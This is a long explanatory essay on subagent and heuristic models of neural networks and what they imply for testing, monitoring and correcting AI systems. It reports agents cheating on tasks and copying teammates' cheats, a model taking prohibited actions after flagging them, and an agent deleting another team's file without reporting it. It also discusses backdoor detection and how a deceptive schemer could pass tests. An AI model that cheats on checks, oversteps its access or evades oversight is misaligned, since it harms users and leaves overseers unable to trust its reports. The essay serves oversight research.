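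Ngo argues against simply adding up the subagents' goals with an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, each want as much cake as possible. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of their wishes would give all the cake to whoever had the larger weight, or, if the weights were equal, would not care how it was divided. A procedure such as "I cut, you choose" protects both and gives neither a reason to lie. Critics reply that any merger that wastes nothing will behave as if it maximised some weighted sum, perhaps after tossing a coin to set the weights. Ngo answers that this works only if the parties can trust each other to be honest and keep to the deal.

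*Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, assumes that goals can act as subagents that understand their situation, and that bargaining between them affects how they develop. However, gradient descent changes a network's weights without needing any part's consent. Ngo responds that an advanced AI might influence its own training, for example by choosing its data or the actions it tries. The post calls the theory "speculative and vague", and it describes what future agents might be like more than what researchers have found in current networks.

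Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop part of this idea mathematically. They treat a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the view that an agent's predictions can also represent what it favours. The whole agent combines the subagents by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

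The weights β sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so it fits a network that adds logits. If component *i* contributes cᵢ(o) to the logit of outcome *o*, we can define Pᵢ(o) as proportional to exp[cᵢ(o)/βᵢ], and the pool will match the network's output exactly.

However, the match holds for any positive weights, so we cannot tell from the network's output which weights are the real ones. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution splits into any number of different subagents. Being able to decompose a network's output this way is therefore no evidence that the network contains subagents in any stronger sense.

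They then ask when every subagent gains by joining. They measure a subagent's welfare by the average log-probability that it assigns to the outcomes, and compare the average under the pool with the average under the subagent's own distribution. Suppose that two subagents share a favourite drink but disagree about the alternatives:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Welfare of each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
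| First subagent alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Second subagent alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |
| Average of probabilities | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Under the logarithmic pool, both subagents gain because each one's dislike of the other's second choice leaves more probability for tea. Lee and colleagues prove that subagents cannot all gain when the pool averages their probabilities. Nor can they all gain when there are only two outcomes. If two subagents prefer different outcomes, any shift toward one's preference is a shift away from the other's, and if they prefer the same outcome, pooling moves one of them further from it. For some groups, no choice of weights lets every subagent gain, and when a subagent does gain, the smaller subagents inside it may lose.

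This measure of welfare makes more sense for preferences than for heuristics that make predictions. A forecaster who correctly gives rain a 60% chance would "gain" from joining a pool that gave it 100%, although the pool's forecast would be worse.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues also use their theory to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to show a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's character Luigi. Their theorem assumes that training increases the weight of a benevolent persona, called Luigi, while the model's overall output stays almost the same.

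Suppose that raising Luigi's weight by 0.2 would shift the output by 0.2 in Luigi's direction, but training allows a shift of only 0.05. Something has to cancel the other 0.15. If an opposed persona, Waluigi, pushes half as strongly in the opposite direction, it can do so by gaining 0.3 in weight. Because the weights must still add up to 1, other components then have to lose a total of 0.5.

The theorem doesn't require Waluigi to grow in every case, since weakening another helpful component would also cancel part of Luigi's push. The simple case the paper highlights, with one opposed component and no loss of weight among the others, cannot occur because the weights must sum to 1. If Luigi gains weight and none of the others loses any, Waluigi has to lose weight. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that the output barely changes. Developers who train a model to be kinder usually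 want its output to change, and then nothing needs to cancel the improvement.

Lee and colleagues also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change to the model. This is plausible because it gives developers another direction in which to adjust the model. But both results are purely mathematical, and they caution that their personas need not correspond to any circuit or character that researchers could find in a real network.

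### What a network has instead of money

The analogy between the betting market and a trained network is exact in some respects and fails in others.

| In the market | Nearest counterpart in a network | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a claim | Probability of an output | Exact if the market pools log-odds, loose if it averages probabilities |
| Wealth | Size of the weights that give a component its influence | A resemblance |
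| Bet | What a component adds to a logit on one input | A resemblance, since the component has nothing to lose on that input |
| Payout | Change in the weights after a training example | A resemblance |
| Price of an intermediate good | Effect of a neuron's activity on the error | A theorem, for stable prices and fixed links |
| Fixed supply of money | None | It fails |
| Wealth changes after every bet | Weights change only during training | It fails once training ends |

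The two traders from the first example show how the rules for wealth and weights differ. Suppose that they are heuristics in a network, and that their log-odds, 2.20 and −0.41, enter a sum with weights of 0.5 each. The sum is 0.90, which gives a probability of 0.71. If the event happens, a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = 0.1 × (1 − 0.71) × the heuristic's log-odds

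The weights become 0.564 and 0.488, and the probability rises to 0.74. As in the market, the better forecaster gains influence and the other loses some. But the weights add up to 1.05, because one heuristic's gain does not have to come from another's loss. Weight decay resembles the rent in *Economy of Minds* because it shrinks components that no longer reduce the error, but it doesn't hold the total constant either.

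Both systems give less credit for a correct forecast when the combined forecast was already good. A trader with a belief of 0.9 increases its wealth by 38% if the price is 0.65, but by only 1% if the price is 0.89. The factor 1 − p has a similar effect in gradient descent, so one mechanism can slow the learning of another.

The resemblance is weaker for components that correct others. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and the combined forecast is 80%. A trader who always puts the probability at 10% will go broke, and the money will go to traders whose beliefs are nearer 60%. In a network, a component that always pushes toward "no" would be just as bad a forecaster, yet gradient descent would strengthen it because it lowers a sum that is too high. The heads that suppress copying are a real example, and they are more like the traders in logical induction, who can react to prices and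 sell whatever is overpriced. Later layers can similarly react to what earlier layers have written, but the earlier layers cannot respond.

The market theories' guarantees do not carry over to networks. The guarantee for Kelly traders requires a fixed supply of money, and the one from Oesterheld and colleagues requires an allowance that gives every hypothesis another chance. Gradient descent has neither, so a better mechanism suppressed by a crude heuristic may never get a fair test.

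Influence also can't shift within a single run the way wealth shifts after each bet, because the weights are fixed by then. Qi and colleagues built the same limitation into *Economy of Minds* by freezing the agents and their bids and stopping all payments before testing. A transformer reading a long prompt could in principle come closer to a market, since it can use earlier tokens to compute which cues predicted them well. To show that this happens, researchers would need to find activity that tracks a heuristic's recent success, then change that activity and check whether the heuristic's influence on the next token also changes.

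## What does the picture imply for overseeing AI systems?

Overseers of an AI system test it before release, monitor it in use, correct its faults and try to judge what it is aiming at. If its behaviour comes from many heuristics that different contexts activate, they can't assume that evidence about its aims from one situation applies to many others, as it would if the system pursued a single goal.

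### A thousand clean tests

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of inputs, and that testers try n inputs chosen at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for inputs like the ones tested.

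Such a test can easily miss a heuristic that responds to a rare context. If the heuristic fires on one input in 10,000 and always causes a failure, 1,000 tests will miss it 90% of the time, and a million uses will then produce about 100 failures. The 0.3% limit is still correct in this case, but not if people start using the system for work where the trigger is common. If the heuristic fires on one input in 20 in that work, the failure rate is 5%.

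Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that context can greatly affect reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that passes an automated check. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. If the record showed the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of them cheated. Testing only single agents would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams.

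In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

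These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but the scores don't show what causes the cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which an agent would get if it cheated in 8% of the runs of every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The results for each scenario wouldn't identify the cause either. A habit of finishing quickly might compete with a habit of following rules and win when the instructions barely mention the rules, but a single policy of cheating whenever the instructions leave room for it could produce cheating in the same runs.

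Testers can learn more by changing one cue at a time. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs, and two cues each add 1 to the log-odds of cheating. One cue raises the rate to 13%, and both raise it to 28%. If the agent instead follows a rule that requires both cues, adding the first will change nothing and adding the second will cause a jump. This test isn't decisive, because a single heuristic that detects the combination could produce the same jump.

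A small number of test runs can also miss frequent cheating. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs without cheating can't rule out a cheating rate as high as 45% on that variant. Even when a model cheats during a test, the measurement can miss it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its figures show what its current tool detects, not how any model behaves in general.

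Cawley (2026) reported Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This worry makes most sense if the same disposition causes cheating on both low-stakes and important tasks. Betley and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea of a shared disposition, since training models on insecure code also changed their behaviour on unrelated subjects. If separate heuristics are responsible, the rate of cheating on small tasks is weaker evidence, in either direction, about cheating on important ones.

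Defenders of the single-goal picture would add that the most dangerous trigger for bad behavior is the difference between a test and real use. A system that had a bad goal and understood its situation well might behave well in every test, so more tests of the same kind would not help. Scattered heuristics would not normally depend on whether anyone was watching, so a wider variety of tests should keep finding them.

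### Normal answers for unusual reasons

Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag answers that look normal but that the model produced for unusual internal reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In its example, a model predicts that cameras will show a diamond still in its vault. The model normally predicts this because the diamond is there, but it would make the same prediction if someone had tampered with the cameras to show a diamond. ARC proposed finding the normal reason for the prediction and checking whether it applies to each new input.

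Nobody can yet find such reasons for a large model, so current detectors rely on statistics. They record a model's internal activity on inputs that researchers trust, then flag inputs that produce different activity. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

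In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". They then trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions. On each arithmetic task, the best detector scored at least 0.97. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, detectors for Llama averaged 0.53 and the best scored 0.74, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. They concluded that no detector worked for all models and tasks.

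The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. This case matters most, because checking the answer can't reveal the problem. However, the detectors may have responded partly to the names, since detection usually became harder when the researchers used a wider range of names.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different method. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and measure its error on a new input after each change. If that error rises and falls with the errors on trusted inputs, the same weights probably produce the new answer and the trusted ones, so the new answer is probably normal. They argue that a hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact has to depend mostly on weights that normal answers hardly use. They tested the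 method on versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

| What triggers the planted behaviour | Best detector based on internal activity | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt, early in training | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
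| A trigger in a model trained to defeat activity-based detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method is resource-intensive, and it needs a set of examples on which researchers trust how the model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. The tests also favour the method, because a planted behaviour has a known trigger and probably a mechanism of its own. When Keenan and colleagues planted two behaviours in one model, each formed a cluster separate from the other and from normal answers.

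A harmful behaviour with several causes is harder to catch, because a detector for one known mechanism will miss every case that another mechanism produces. If the known mechanism accounts for 60% of cases, even a perfect detector for it will miss the other 40%.

A detector that looks for any departure from normal avoids this problem, but it can miss wrong answers that come from a normal mechanism, as when the familiar-name signal led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with the wrong paper. If a model combines many heuristics in different ways, the detector may also flag a harmless new combination.

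Even a good detector will produce many false alarms when bad answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones. In a million answers, it will flag 95 of the 100 bad ones along with about 50,000 good ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that takes little compute, then applying their own method only to the cases it flags.

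Using several detectors helps only if they miss different bad answers. If two detectors each miss 20% of bad answers, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are unrelated and 20% when their mistakes are identical. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of detectors based on internal activity were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 to 0.99), but their correlation with a detector based on how much each attention head affected the answer was only 0.60. The attention-head detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the overall results.

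If a system deceived people in pursuit of one goal, its planning might leave a similar trace each time, and one detector could then catch many forms of deception. Researchers can't test this with planted backdoors. Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative to a detector, because Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that researchers did not find when they traced its answer.

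### After a behaviour disappears

Once overseers find a harmful behaviour, they may remove a mechanism that causes it or train the model to stop. Suppose a harmful answer has baseline log-odds of −2, and two mechanisms each add 3. The model then gives the harmful answer 98% of the time. Removing one mechanism lowers this only to 73%, and self-repair could make the drop even smaller. An overseer might conclude that the mechanism was unimportant, although removing both would lower the rate to 12%.

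Training mainly changes the mechanisms that are active on the training examples, so a mechanism that responds to other contexts may keep its strength. Even an active mechanism can survive, because the pressure to change fades once the model gives the right answer. The model may have learned only to outweigh the old mechanism, which could determine the output again on an input where the new influence is weak. Boosting a model's reliable components also leaves the faulty ones intact.

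A clean result on the original examples therefore isn't enough. Several further checks could show whether the behaviour has another cause:

| Check | Result that would suggest a remaining cause |
|---|---|
| Test the behaviour in contexts and wordings that the correction did not cover | It still appears there |
| Remove the known mechanism, then remove others as well | A component that seemed unimportant now has a large effect |
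| Examine internal activity on the inputs that used to cause the problem | The old mechanism is still active but outweighed |
| Train the model further on unrelated material and test again | The behaviour quickly returns |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the first kind of check to cheating. It builds detectable opportunities to cheat into computer tasks, then varies how much the instructions reveal about them. This shows whether an instruction prevents only the cheats it describes or also ones its writer did not anticipate.

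Overseers should also test related behaviour, since a correction may have side effects. Lee and colleagues' theorem about opposed personas describes one way this could happen, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

Vaid's experiments show that rejecting individual cheats is a weak form of correction. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. One example could have a lasting effect without any change to the agents' weights.

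The single-goal picture also predicts that behaviour will survive a narrow correction, because an agent that still has its goal can look for another way to reach it. Survival alone doesn't favour either picture, so it is more informative to look at what replaces the old behaviour. A common goal becomes more likely if the agent finds new methods that all lead to the same outcome, while separate heuristics are the better explanation if what remains is a mixture of old habits with no common purpose.

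### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent goals

Overseers also want to know whether a system's failures serve a purpose. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached this by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

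Suppose a model passes a fraction p of its attempts at a programming task with one pass-or-fail test. Its squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so variance's share of the error is p. The share is 0 for a model that always fails and 0.8 for one that fails a fifth of its attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a curved surface.

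| What changed | Effect on variance's share of the error |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose across the tasks and models tested |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Larger transformer imitating the step-by-step procedure | Rose |
| Larger allowance for reasoning | Fell slightly for most models |
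| Averaging several answers | Fell |

Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E but left the bias unchanged. If a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers cuts its error from 0.20 to 0.08, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.04. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

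The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an important exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, because a capable model would then learn the wrong aim reliably. In those cases, they worried that bias would make up most of the error. They did not think this problem meaningfully affected their own tasks.

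In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the share of a system's error due to variance reveals little about whether the system has coherent goals. A system that rarely makes mistakes could competently pursue a harmful goal, even if most of its mistakes were inconsistent. Many of the questions also tested ability, and a small model that fails a science question is not pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM added that a deceptive schemer, an AI that hides its real aims during testing, could appear friendly and inconsistent.

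Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which it acts on its goal. The score also wouldn't distinguish sabotage from carelessness in the programming example, where an agent that deliberately sabotaged a fifth of its attempts would get 0.8, the same as one that failed a fifth of them through carelessness. A commenter made a related point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is often to vary one's play at random.

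Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. In another reply, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment.

The result on reasoning length is the strongest, but its cause is uncertain. Longer reasoning might go with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer choices seem plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern would come from the questions rather than from how the models work.

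*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes ways to find out why an agent fails. Testers could repeat the important information just before the decision, in case the agent had lost track of it. They could also give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with its values. The author expects few to persist, but has not run the experiment.

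One can still reasonably argue that the study bears on goals. A commenter who defended it pointed out that a highly capable agent with the wrong goal should usually know the best way to reach that goal and choose that way every time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not such an agent, though weak evidence when the tests are exam questions.

Inconsistent errors aren't good evidence for competing heuristics, because a single general procedure with noisy steps could also produce them. When mechanisms do compete, the variance depends on how evenly matched they are rather than on how many there are. If one mechanism outweighs another by 0.1 in log-odds, the model will choose the stronger one's answer 52% of the time and appear inconsistent. If the difference is 5, it will choose that answer 99% of the time, although the same two mechanisms are competing.

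### Is internal disagreement a safeguard?

When many mechanisms influence each decision, the others can keep a faulty one from causing a disaster, but they offer less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three mechanisms judge whether an action is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. A majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Mechanisms that learned together from the same data are likely to fall somewhere in between.

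Mechanisms in a network also differ in strength. If nine mechanisms each subtract 0.5 from the log-odds of a harmful action and one adds 6, the total is 1.5, and the system takes the action 82% of the time. Disagreement among mechanisms protects people only if the mechanisms opposing harm are strong enough when they are needed.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions during cybersecurity exercises, then took those actions anyway. However, what a model writes is an imperfect guide to its internal mechanisms.

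A system may be unsafe even if every part is safe when tested alone. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers store files for reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Two rules that are harmless on a private computer could produce this result, one for deleting the largest files first and one for stopping when there is enough space. The system also needed a rule about other people's files, and testing the first two rules separately would not have shown that this one was missing.

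Vaid found something similar in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent is much more complicated than a heuristic, so this isn't direct evidence about what happens inside a single model. But it shows that parts which rarely fail can fail more often when the output of one becomes the input of another, as happens between the layers of a neural network.

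Removing every part that looks harmful in isolation could make a system worse, because some parts, such as the heads that suppress copying, are useful only for correcting others.

Some defenders of the single-goal picture expect internal disagreement to fade as agents become more capable and learn to avoid the losses it causes. If they are right, overseers who rely on that disagreement would have to check that it remains after each round of training. They would also need to test the complete system with the tools, instructions and other agents it will have in use, since none of its parts will operate under those conditions alone.
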